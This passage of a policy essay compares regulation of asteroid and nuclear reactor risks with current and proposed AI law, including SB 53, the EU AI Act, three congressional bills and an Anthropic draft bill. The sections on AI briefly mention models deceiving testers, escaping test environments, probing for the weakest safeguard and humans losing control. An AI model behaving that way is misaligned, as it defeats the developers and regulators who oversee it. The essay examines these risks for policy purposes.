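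Deflection also depends on time. After ten years, a push that changes an asteroid's speed by 2 centimetres a second has shifted it about 6,300 kilometres, roughly Earth's radius, from where it would otherwise have been. After one year, the shift is only 630 kilometres. The shape of the orbit usually increases these distances, but an early push still shifts the asteroid much farther than a late one.

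### Posner's $12 billion

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, the American judge and economist Richard Posner considered the impact of an asteroid two kilometres wide. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, gives Posner's inputs as 1.5 billion deaths, $2 million per life and a yearly probability of about 1 in 250,000. The total loss would be $3 quadrillion, and dividing it by 250,000 gives an expected loss of $12 billion a year.

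Posner himself worked backward from NASA's spending on the danger, which was then about $4 million a year. That would equal the expected loss only if the probability were about 1 in 750 million. The estimated probability was 3,000 times higher, so he concluded that the government should spend more. A 2017 column in Insurance Journal calculated the $12 billion from his figures and compared it with a budget that had by then reached $50 million.

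The probability is the most certain of the three inputs. According to Parson's review, objects one to two kilometres across hit Earth once every 100,000 to one million years, which gives an expected loss of $3 billion to $30 billion a year. The death toll is less certain. According to the Insurance Journal column, an asteroid nearly a mile wide could kill tens of millions of people if it hit a heavily populated area. With 50 million deaths, the expected loss is only $400 million a year. A toll of 1.5 billion makes sense only if the effects reach far beyond the blast, for instance because dust blocks sunlight and harvests fail.

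The value assigned to a life changes the answer most. At the $9.1 million that US agencies have used for an American life, the expected loss is about $55 billion a year. Posner chose a lower figure partly because such values come from the pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, and The Harvard Crimson notes that workers in poor countries may have to accept far less. Boslough (2019) instead uses what governments spend to save lives, citing rescues of migrants in the Mediterranean that cost about $1,000 per life saved. At that value, the expected loss is $6 million a year. But the cost of a rescue is a poor measure of what a life is worth, because it shows only how cheaply some lives can be saved.

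Two estimates give some support to the middle of this range. Posner's inputs imply an average of 6,000 deaths a year, and Parson gives 1,000 to 10,000 for asteroids of all sizes.

The $12 billion also does not reflect later discoveries. An earlier survey, Spaceguard, aimed to find 90% of near-Earth objects wider than one kilometre, and astronomers have found none that will hit Earth in the next century. If they have reached 90%, only the undiscovered tenth still poses a danger in that time, and the expected loss falls to about $1.2 billion a year.

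Even a correct total wouldn't settle the budget. Parson points out that spending should depend on how much each extra dollar reduces the risk. If a cheap telescope could remove the danger, governments should spend only the price of the telescope, so the expected loss is a ceiling on spending. By 2020 the US planetary defence budget was $150 million a year, according to RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020). That is about 1% of the $12 billion and an eighth of the $1.2 billion, so the programme pays for itself if it averts an eighth of the remaining loss. That seems likely, given years of warning and a deflection method that has worked once.

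In a column for Project Syndicate, Posner argued that spending is low because politicians serve short terms and gain little by preventing a disaster that will probably come after they leave office. He added that countries hope others will pay, since the same telescope protects them all.

### What stronger buildings would cost

If the world spends about $10 trillion a year on construction, to take a round figure, reinforcement that raised costs by 1% would add $100 billion a year. That is eight times Posner's entire expected loss, and the reinforcement would prevent almost none of that loss. A two-kilometre asteroid could destroy an area the size of France, and stronger walls can't help people elsewhere whose crops have failed.

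Smaller impacts are more frequent, but they hardly strengthen the case for reinforcing buildings. In 1908 an asteroid about 50 metres wide exploded over Siberia and flattened a circle of forest 50 kilometres across. Parson puts impacts of this size at one every few centuries. If one comes every 300 years and lands at random, a given building has about a 1 in 78 million chance each year of being within the area flattened. The expected damage to a $10 million building is then 13 cents a year, compared with about $3,900 from earthquakes in Memphis. Counting the lives of 100 occupants, at $9.1 million each, raises the expected loss to only about $12 a year. Reinforcement that added 1% to the price of the building would cost about $2,700 a year, on the same terms as the Memphis example.

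Stronger windows might reduce injuries from the smallest blasts. An object about 18 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured more than a thousand people, mostly through broken glass, but killed nobody. But every city would need these windows, because nobody knows which one will be hit next.

Reinforcing buildings against asteroids would not be worth the money even if astronomers could give no warning, because impacts are so rare at any one place and no structure could withstand a large one. Monitoring is enough for asteroids only because the warning can come years ahead and a spacecraft may be able to prevent the impact. Without a way to deflect asteroids, even 50 years' notice would only let people evacuate the area threatened by a small one, and they would have nowhere to go to escape a large one.

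### Small asteroids and comets

Those conditions often do not hold for small asteroids. According to Marks, more than a million near-Earth objects are at least as large as the Siberian one, and astronomers were tracking about 25,000 of them in 2021. For most of the others, there could be no warning before the explosion.

Asteroids must be tracked after they are found, and small ones fade quickly. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) describes a simulation, by the team behind the Webb observations, of a ten-metre asteroid on the same path as 2024 YR4. Ground telescopes would have lost sight of it before they could rule out an impact with Earth, but Webb could have followed it for long enough. The team's paper, *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026), warns that follow-up observations could become the bottleneck.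 New surveys should find hundreds of thousands of objects, and Webb has many other uses. Ten-metre asteroids generally explode high in the atmosphere and do little harm, so the gap in tracking is more serious for asteroids several times wider.

Long-period comets are harder to prepare for. They come from the outer solar system on orbits so long that astronomers have usually never seen them, and a catalogue of nearby asteroids doesn't include them. Marks says that telescopes could not detect a ten-kilometre object, the size of the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, until it was about as close to the Sun as Jupiter is. It could then reach Earth in less than a year, and preparing a mission from scratch would take far longer. Asteroid impacts are around 100 times more likely than comet impacts, but a comet can carry more than 100 times the energy, so the two may be about equally dangerous.

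A spacecraft built in advance and kept ready for launch would shorten the response, though it would still depend on someone spotting the comet.

### Does policy neglect the worst case?

Marks argues that planetary defence gives too much weight to probability and too little to severity. Governments concentrate on asteroids that could destroy a city because these are the most likely to hit, and treat an impact that could end civilisation as too improbable to prepare for now. He saw the same emphasis in a draft report by the US National Academies, which said that comets posed a much lower "risk" than near-Earth objects. After he objected that risk includes consequences, the final version replaced "risk" with "probability".

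He also argues that surveys alone don't reduce the danger. If an undiscovered object is already on course for Earth, finding a thousand harmless ones doesn't divert it. This is true, but budgets have to be based on what people know, and each object found to be harmless leaves fewer that could be the dangerous one. His point better supports pairing surveys with a way to deflect whatever they find.

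Marks wants the greatest feasible effort, including nuclear explosives ready for launch, because he considers them the only mature technology that could stop a ten-kilometre object. According to Parson's review, such impacts happen once every 50 to 100 million years, which is a chance of at most about 1 in 500,000 per century. Nuclear interceptors would therefore make the world safer only if they added less than that to the chance of a comparable disaster through war, accident or misuse, and nobody can show that they would add so little. Marks replies that waiting for a safer technology is pointless because any technology able to deflect a large object could also do great harm, but that potential for harm is equally a reason to hesitate before building any of them.

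How much weight the worst case deserves depends on whether future generations count. If a ten-kilometre impact has a yearly probability of 1 in 100 million and would kill six billion people, the expected loss at $2 million per life is $240 million a year, after doubling it, as Posner did, to include people who would never be born. That is far below the $12 billion for the two-kilometre asteroid. If all the generations that might have followed count in full, extinction outweighs everything else. According to RealClearScience, the economist Jason Matheny calculated that spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence would be justified even if humanity expected to die out within a generation.

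Marks makes a good case for searching more of the sky and for preparing non-nuclear missions in advance. The case for nuclear interceptors is much weaker. Neither he nor his opponents propose strengthening buildings, so they disagree about how much monitoring and readiness to pay for.

### Verdict

Damaging asteroid impacts are extremely rare at any one place, though the largest could kill billions. Astronomers cannot predict where the next one will strike until they have found the object and calculated its orbit, so a building requirement would have to cover the whole world. They can give years or decades of warning for catalogued asteroids, but may give less than a year for a comet and none for a small asteroid. Surveys cost at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while even slightly strengthening all new buildings would cost about $100 billion. No ordinary building can withstand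 a large impact, but deflection has worked once, on a small asteroid. Asteroids therefore warrant monitoring and a response prepared in advance, but not a design mandate.

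## Nuclear reactors: safeguards against accidents that had not yet happened

Unlike an earthquake or an asteroid strike, a reactor accident is possible only because someone has built a reactor, so a government can withhold a licence until the design is safe enough. Governments began to do this before any nuclear power station had suffered a disaster. American reactors had had containment buildings for about two decades when a reactor core at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted in 1979. The containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no comparable building. More than 200,000 people had to leave the area permanently, according to the nuclear policy analysts Acton and Hibbs.

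### Planning for imagined accidents

Reactor fuel continues to give off heat after the chain reaction stops. If nothing carries that heat away, the fuel melts and can release radioactive material.

Regulators draw up a list of design-basis accidents, which a plant must be able to withstand without a dangerous release. A standard example is the sudden break of the largest pipe that carries cooling water. Whether or not such a pipe has ever broken, the applicant must show by calculation that emergency pumps would still cool the core, even if an important component failed at the same moment.

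The design must also put several barriers between the fuel and the public. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, lists the typical ones for a water-cooled reactor: the solid fuel itself, the metal tubes around it, the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment, a sealed structure of steel and concrete. Engineers call this approach defence in depth. Because people and equipment will sometimes fail, it aims to ensure that no single failure causes a release. It also includes monitoring for faults and planning evacuations, but these supplement the barriers rather than replace them.

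### Estimating an accident nobody has seen

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely accidents are, which a list of design-basis accidents doesn't show. They calculate the frequency of a rare accident from the failure rates of ordinary parts. Meltdowns are too rare to provide good statistics, but plants have tested their emergency generators many thousands of times. Engineers draw an event tree, which starts with a fault and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. Multiplying the fault's frequency by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of the outcome at its end.

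Suppose that a plant loses outside power once in 25 years. It has two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails one time in 20, so both fail one time in 400. With these and other made-up numbers, the branch that ends in a meltdown looks like this:

| Step | Chance | Frequency so far |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses outside power | 1 in 25 a year | 1 in 25 a year |
| Both generators fail | 1 in 400 | 1 in 10,000 a year |
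| Power doesn't return before the batteries run out | 1 in 4 | 1 in 40,000 a year |
| The crew can't connect a portable pump in time | 1 in 5 | 1 in 200,000 a year |

Engineers draw similar trees for burst pipes, fires and other faults, then add up every branch that ends in core damage. The usual US benchmark for the total is one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. This branch accounts for a twentieth of the benchmark. If all of the world's 400 or so reactors exactly met the benchmark, one of them would suffer core damage about every 25 years.

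The multiplication assumes that the generators fail independently. If contaminated fuel disables both one time in 100, the chance of losing both rises from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 80, and the frequency of a meltdown rises from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 40,000. A single cause that disables everything at once, such as the 2011 tsunami at Fukushima, is far worse.

### Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-east Japan sent a tsunami into two similar nuclear plants: Fukushima Daiichi, owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and Onagawa, owned by Tohoku Electric. Both plants had the same regulator, and Onagawa was 60 kilometres closer to the epicentre (Ryu and Meshkati, *Onagawa*, 2014).

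In 1967, TEPCO lowered the ground for Fukushima's main buildings from 35 metres above sea level to 10, to save construction costs and make it easier to bring in equipment. The licence assumed a maximum tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height at a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile.

Tohoku Electric also began with a tsunami estimate of about 3 metres. A committee of experts warned that earthquakes like the one in 869 could produce a higher wave, and considered a site about 15 metres high sufficient. The company chose 14.8 metres, according to two of its engineers, Sasagawa and Hirata (2012), in *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant*.

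The estimated tsunami heights later rose at both plants. Onagawa's reached 9.1 metres in the 1980s and 13.6 metres in 2002, still below the level of the site. TEPCO raised its main estimate for Fukushima to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009, and raised some pump motors in response. But a trial calculation in about 2008, using a newer earthquake model, gave around 15 metres. TEPCO asked a civil engineering society to review the models and took no precautions in the meantime. It told the regulator about the results on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

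The tsunami rose to 14 or 15 metres around much of the Fukushima plant. All seven outside power lines had failed, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the flood disabled all but one of the emergency generators. Three reactor cores melted. At Onagawa, the tsunami reached about 13 metres. The earthquake had lowered the ground by about a metre, and a table from the American Nuclear Society puts the site at 13.8 metres, so the water stopped less than a metre below it. Some water entered a basement, but the plant released no radioactive material, as Obonai, Watanabe and Hirata (2014) report. Height wasn't Onagawa's only advantage, because it also kept one of its five outside power lines.

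Sediment layers suggest that huge tsunamis have struck the region about once every 1,000 years. If such a tsunami disables the power lines, generators and pumps together, then no matter how reliable each generator is, the chance of a meltdown is close to 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the US benchmark.

Monitoring helped little during the accident. Fuel damage in reactor 1 began three or four hours after the earthquake. The flood had cut power to the instruments, and almost three hours passed before the operators had reason to suspect that emergency cooling had failed. They took batteries from their own cars to get the gauges working. The other two cores lasted about 43 and 77 hours, but the crew still couldn't save them. The useful warning had come about three years earlier, from the trial calculation. TEPCO then had time to move or seal its generators, but nobody with the authority to act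 did so.

The law required Fukushima to have tsunami protection, but the requirement was based on too small a wave. The IAEA found that Japan didn't require plant owners to reassess these hazards as knowledge improved, and that its tsunami guidelines set no specific criteria. The Onagawa plant survived because its owner did more than the regulator required.

Sources disagree on whether stricter regulation would have prevented the Fukushima accident. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) concluded that the plant would have withstood the tsunami if TEPCO had upgraded it to the best available standard. *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Osaka court rejected evacuees' claims against the government, on the grounds that regulating TEPCO could hardly have prevented the accident. The court's reasoning is plausible for a sea wall, which might have been built too low, but less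 convincing for watertight generator rooms or generators on higher ground, which would help against waves of many different heights.

The threat of lawsuits didn't prevent the Fukushima accident. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13 trillion yen, about $90 billion, for failing to act. It held that operators must prevent a nuclear accident even if the chance is remote, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). A higher court reversed the ruling, finding that the tsunami forecasts were not pressing enough to require immediate action, as MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports. The shareholders appealed. TEPCO would probably have gone bankrupt without government support, according to USALI's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters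 Like Fukushima*, so it was judgment-proof in Shavell's sense.

### When an existing plant must change

Adding safeguards to a finished reactor is expensive, and the owner may have to shut the plant down during the work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore applies a backfit test, set out in eCFR's *Backfitting*. The NRC can generally order an upgrade to an existing plant only if the upgrade would bring a "substantial increase" in protection that justifies the cost.

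The main exception is for upgrades necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. The NRC must order these whatever they cost, although it may consider cost when choosing between ways of achieving the same protection. The rule sets a minimum level of safety and applies something like the p × L test only to improvements above it. The NRC can redefine what counts as adequate, and doing so changes which upgrades are subject to that test.

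Three decisions show how the NRC weighs safety against cost. The first concerned new designs. In 2009, eight years after the September 11 attacks, the agency began requiring applicants to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the reactor. They had to show that the core would stay cool or the containment would stay intact, according to the aviation website AVI-GO. The NRC did not consider the rule necessary for adequate protection. It calculated the costs but not the benefits, and described the main benefit as an "improvement in knowledge". It expected the costs to be mostly for the analysis and its review, because the large reactors of the time already had strong containments.

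The aircraft rule will lapse on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC extends it. In *The Sunset Rule* (2026), the NRC argues that tighter airline security has made an attack less likely, and that protecting newer, smaller reactors would cost much more because they may not have heavy containments. It also expects these designs to be less prone to large releases. Some commenters objected that a remaining rule on fires and explosions covers only the response after an impact, not the design of the plant. The NRC agreed that the aircraft rule relies more on design and less on operators, but replied that the law doesn't require this extra protection. It has promised a full cost-benefit analysis before removing the rule.

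After Fukushima, the NRC also ordered changes at existing plants. In March 2012 it required plans for extreme natural events, including using portable equipment if a plant lost all power. The agency treated these measures as necessary for adequate protection, so they didn't have to pass the cost test. It also ordered better vents at 31 reactors with designs similar to Fukushima's. A vent releases steam before the pressure breaks the containment, but Fukushima's operators had struggled to open theirs without power. In 2013 the NRC strengthened the vent order so that the vents would still work after the core had melted.

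The third decision was about filters. A vent can save the containment, but it lets radioactive material out with the steam, and a filter would catch much of it. In 2012 NRC staff recommended making filters compulsory, even though their own figures were unfavourable. Slides from the NRC give these costs and benefits per plant:

| Upgrade | Cost | Benefit if core damage has a yearly chance of 1 in 50,000 | Benefit if the chance is 1 in 5,000 |
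|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger vent | $2.0 million | $0.9 million | $9.4 million |
| Stronger vent with filter | $16.1 million | $1.6 million | $16.5 million |

The stronger vent is worth its cost if the yearly chance of core damage is above about 1 in 23,000. The filter adds $14.1 million to the cost but only $7.1 million to the benefit, even if that chance is 1 in 5,000. It would pay for itself only if the chance were above about 1 in 2,500, which is four times the US benchmark.

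The staff argued that the risk estimates were uncertain and that a filter would hold back radioactive material regardless of how the plant's crew responded. They also noted that 38 of the 44 boiling water reactors outside the United States had filters or had committed to them. In March 2013 the commissioners voted 3–2 to postpone the decision, according to National Geographic's *U.S. Nuclear Regulators Defer Decision on Vent Filters*. The chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, voted for filters and said the deserted villages around Fukushima had influenced her, according to a New York Times report quoted by SEJ (2013).

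The staff dropped the recommendation two years later. In a memo, *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, the agency's executive director, Satorius (2015), explained that a more detailed analysis gave a lower frequency of core damage. Pumping in water from outside would also protect the containment in many accidents, and some releases would bypass a filter. The individual risk of fatal cancer was already less than a tenth of the limit in the NRC's safety goals. In August 2015 the commissioners voted 3–1 to stop work on a vent rule, according to Enformable's *A Fukushima Lesson Unlearned* (2015), which criticised the decision.

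Commissioner Kristine Svinicki argued that too many things would have to go wrong before a plant needed a filter. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question* replied that the same things would have to go wrong before a plant needed an unfiltered vent, which she and her colleagues had unanimously required. The reply defeats her argument but not the cost argument, since a filtered vent costs eight times as much as an unfiltered one.

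The safety goals are a poor way to judge filters because they cover deaths but not lost homes and farmland. 张 reports that more than 20,000 people had still not returned home 15 years after the Fukushima accident. The 2012 estimates included economic losses and still weighed against filters, but they depended on how large the NRC expected those losses to be.

### The objection that AI has no precedent

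Regulators required containment for nuclear reactors without waiting for a disaster. In 1975, a US study using event trees found that a severe accident could overwhelm the type of containment later involved at Fukushima. Engineers can therefore find real weaknesses before a disaster if they understand how a machine works and how it could fail. This partly answers people who accept building codes but reject the comparison with AI because earthquakes have precedents and an AI catastrophe has none.

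The accident record is also fairly close to the benchmark, though worse. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, or 2.5 times the benchmark rate. This is only a rough check, because five is a small number and four of the reactors were not subject to US rules.

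Applying the method to AI is much harder. A diesel generator changes little from year to year, so its past failures are a good guide to future ones. Developers often replace an AI model within months, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how often a model will deceive its testers. Event trees are also poorly suited to deliberate attacks. The NRC's analysis of vents left out sabotage and terrorism, and the agency never calculated the benefit of its aircraft rule. An attacker looks for the weakest safeguard, and a capable AI system might do the same.

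Unlike a reactor accident, losing control of AI systems more powerful than people could be irreversible, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She proposes that a government-run AI project have a team that estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. These estimates would make the project's assumptions easier to challenge, but without failure data they would be mostly expert opinion.

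The lack of a past disaster is therefore not a good reason to reject every AI mandate. The reactor example supports requiring safeguards that, like a containment building, are useful even if the probability of an accident is uncertain. It gives much less support to requiring developers to prove that the risk of catastrophe is below some figure such as 1 in 10,000. Developers can still measure smaller failures, such as how often a model gets out of a test environment, and use the results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.

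### Did safety rules stop reactor building?

American utilities ordered no new reactors for about 30 years after 1978, and critics blame regulation for making them too expensive. One rule that critics now object to requires plants to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when the doses are already below the legal limits. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), companies complain that "reasonable" is subjective and leads to requirements that safety doesn't justify. *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping the phrase but keeping the dose limits. Excessive rules can also cause deaths if utilities burn coal instead, because coal smoke kills people every year without any accident.

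The critics are right that extra safety eventually stops being worth its cost. The Carnegie Endowment said the Fukushima cleanup might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If an accident costs $200 billion and happens once in 10,000 reactor-years, the expected loss is $20 million a year for each reactor. A large reactor produces about 8 million megawatt-hours a year, worth $400 million at $50 each. Removing all the remaining risk would therefore be worth about 5% of the reactor's revenue, or 0.5% if the reactor were already ten times safer.

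Defenders of regulation reply that the rules were not the only cause of the slump. Electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected in the 1970s, and high interest rates made long construction projects more expensive. The timing of a rule also matters, because changing a half-built plant can require tearing out finished work. According to Power Magazine, the NRC's 2026 proposals would set clearer rules for design changes after construction starts. This could save money without making new designs less safe.

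Critics say other proposals would reduce protection more directly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) describes planned changes to security rules as a way to save owners money at the risk of meltdowns. Mandated safeguards can be affordable. The stronger vents cost about $2 million per plant, or 0.5% of a large reactor's annual revenue.

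### Verdict

Core damage has happened about once in 4,000 reactor-years, and a single accident can cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Regulators know where every reactor is and who runs it, so they can set requirements for each site. Studies of natural hazards may give years of warning, but operators may have only hours once cooling fails. Safeguards are usually cheaper to include in a new design than to add to a finished plant, where a vent may be affordable but a filter may fail the cost test. Containment and backup cooling can work and can be inspected, but they may fail together if designers underestimate a hazard. Reactors therefore warrant mandatory design-level safeguards, with regular reassessment of hazards and a cost test for upgrades beyond adequate protection.

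## What AI law requires now and what is proposed

To get a licence to run a reactor, an American power company must show that the design can withstand specified accidents. No US statute requires anything similar of a company that trains an AI model. Existing and proposed AI rules require developers to report on their models, test them or build protection into them. Reporting and testing are forms of monitoring, so only rules of the third kind are design mandates, and there are few of them.

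Much of the law so far relies on safety frameworks, documents in which a developer explains how it will identify, measure and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish and follow these frameworks. There is much less agreement on who should decide what goes into them.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model. All frontier developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15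 days.

The law leaves the choice of safeguards to the companies. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own practices while public bodies check their claims. The resulting evidence is supposed to inform later rules. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

SB 53 therefore requires a company to have a safety framework, but a vague framework is hard to violate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. A company can also weaken its framework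 if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This leaves out damage spread across many smaller incidents. If a model carried out 1,000 separate cyberattacks that cost $2 million each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold.

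FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident generally requires actual harm, such as death or injury, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A model could therefore break out of a test environment without its developer having to report it, as long as it hurt and deceived no one. This gap is serious because engineers estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown from records of thousands of small failures, and harmless escapes are the closest thing AI has to such a record.

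### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some safeguards at the design level, but its most specific design rules apply to particular uses of AI, not to the most capable models. The Act classes systems as high-risk if, for example, they screen job applicants, assess people for loans or help run critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems to keep logs automatically, let a person oversee and interrupt them, and resist errors and cyberattacks. These are performance requirements, since the provider chooses how to meet them.

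All of these features have to be in the system before anyone uses it, but logs help investigators after an incident, and human oversight works only if the person notices a problem. Resistance to errors and attacks is the clearest design-level safeguard.

The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.

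Different duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, and report serious incidents. They must also reduce systemic risks and protect the models adequately against theft and tampering. These last two duties require safeguards, but the Act doesn't state how much risk may remain or how strong the protection must be.

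Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories have to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for risk management. The framework therefore has to satisfy someone outside the company, although the company still chooses most of its safeguards. The Act's penalties are also much heavier than California's, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

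### Promises to the White House

The US federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House.

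The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies accepted in December. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board-level review of compliance.

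The technical controls could turn out to be design-level safeguards, but each company will write its own standards for them. The accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company that drops one of these commitments faces no legal penalty.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress has three main proposals to make this sort of oversight law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

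| Bill | Who tests the models | Main federal control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Revised House bill |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release | Announced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards and power to block release | House discussion draft |

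Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party, but Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version. According to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July bill would require developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. The regulator would set minimum requirements for the framework document, but not for how safe a model has to be.

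The largest developers, which spend at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. It would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This is a weaker standard than the p × L test, which compares the cost of one more safeguard with its benefit. A model with benefits of $50 billion a year and an expected catastrophic loss of $5 billion would meet the bill's standard even if the company had refused to spend $100 million on a safeguard that would halve the loss.

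Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This makes it the closest of the three to reactor licensing. Schiff had already argued for legally required independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). Requiring approval gives the government strong leverage, because the company earns nothing from the model until it complies. But it can't prevent harm from a model that the company is still training or using internally.

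The SAFE AI Act would also cover internal use. Government evaluators would test models before a company deployed them to its own staff or the public, and the models would have to meet government safety standards. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that violations would carry civil penalties and that states could adopt stronger rules.

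Of the three, SAFE AI offers the most direct route to a design mandate, because a government standard could require a specific level of protection in every frontier model. Hashim and colleagues consider timing its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Developers could release several generations of models before any standard applied.

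A regulator would also need enough staff to do the testing. OpenAI has proposed a similar plan, under which companies would submit models for assessment before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) says this requirement would be only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. It adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This is an advantage of good localizability, since a handful of companies is far easier to inspect than San Francisco's 4,400 weak apartment blocks.

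A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would write one safeguard directly into law by requiring developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

### California's November recommendations

California may move away from SB 53's reliance on company-written plans before Congress passes anything. In November 2026 the state published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts and the state's emergency services office. The recommendations, as described in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent organisations would test models during training, development and deployment.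 Companies would report more safety incidents and prepare verified shutdown procedures. The state could order an emergency shutdown or cap the use of AI to build its successors.

The recommendations are not law, but California already has some of what is needed to carry them out. Two recently signed laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors. The recommended package combines baseline standards, which could require built-in protection, with incident reports and emergency orders, which depend on someone noticing a problem. Wider reporting could still be valuable, especially if it covered escapes that cause no injury.

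### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

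These thresholds resemble those in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. The requirement that the risk be imminent matters more for the choice between design and monitoring, because the government could act only after someone had detected a danger that was about to cause harm. A weakness that made a disaster more likely over the next few years, such as poor containment, would probably not qualify. FRONTIER's emergency orders have the same limitation.

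Anthropic's draft would also make the response slower, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the department could issue an order itself and defend it afterwards. A court decision adds a fourth step to the usual three of detection, decision and action. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the extra step lowers the chance of preventing the loss from 73% to 66%. If each succeeds 80% of the time, the chance falls from 51% to 41%.

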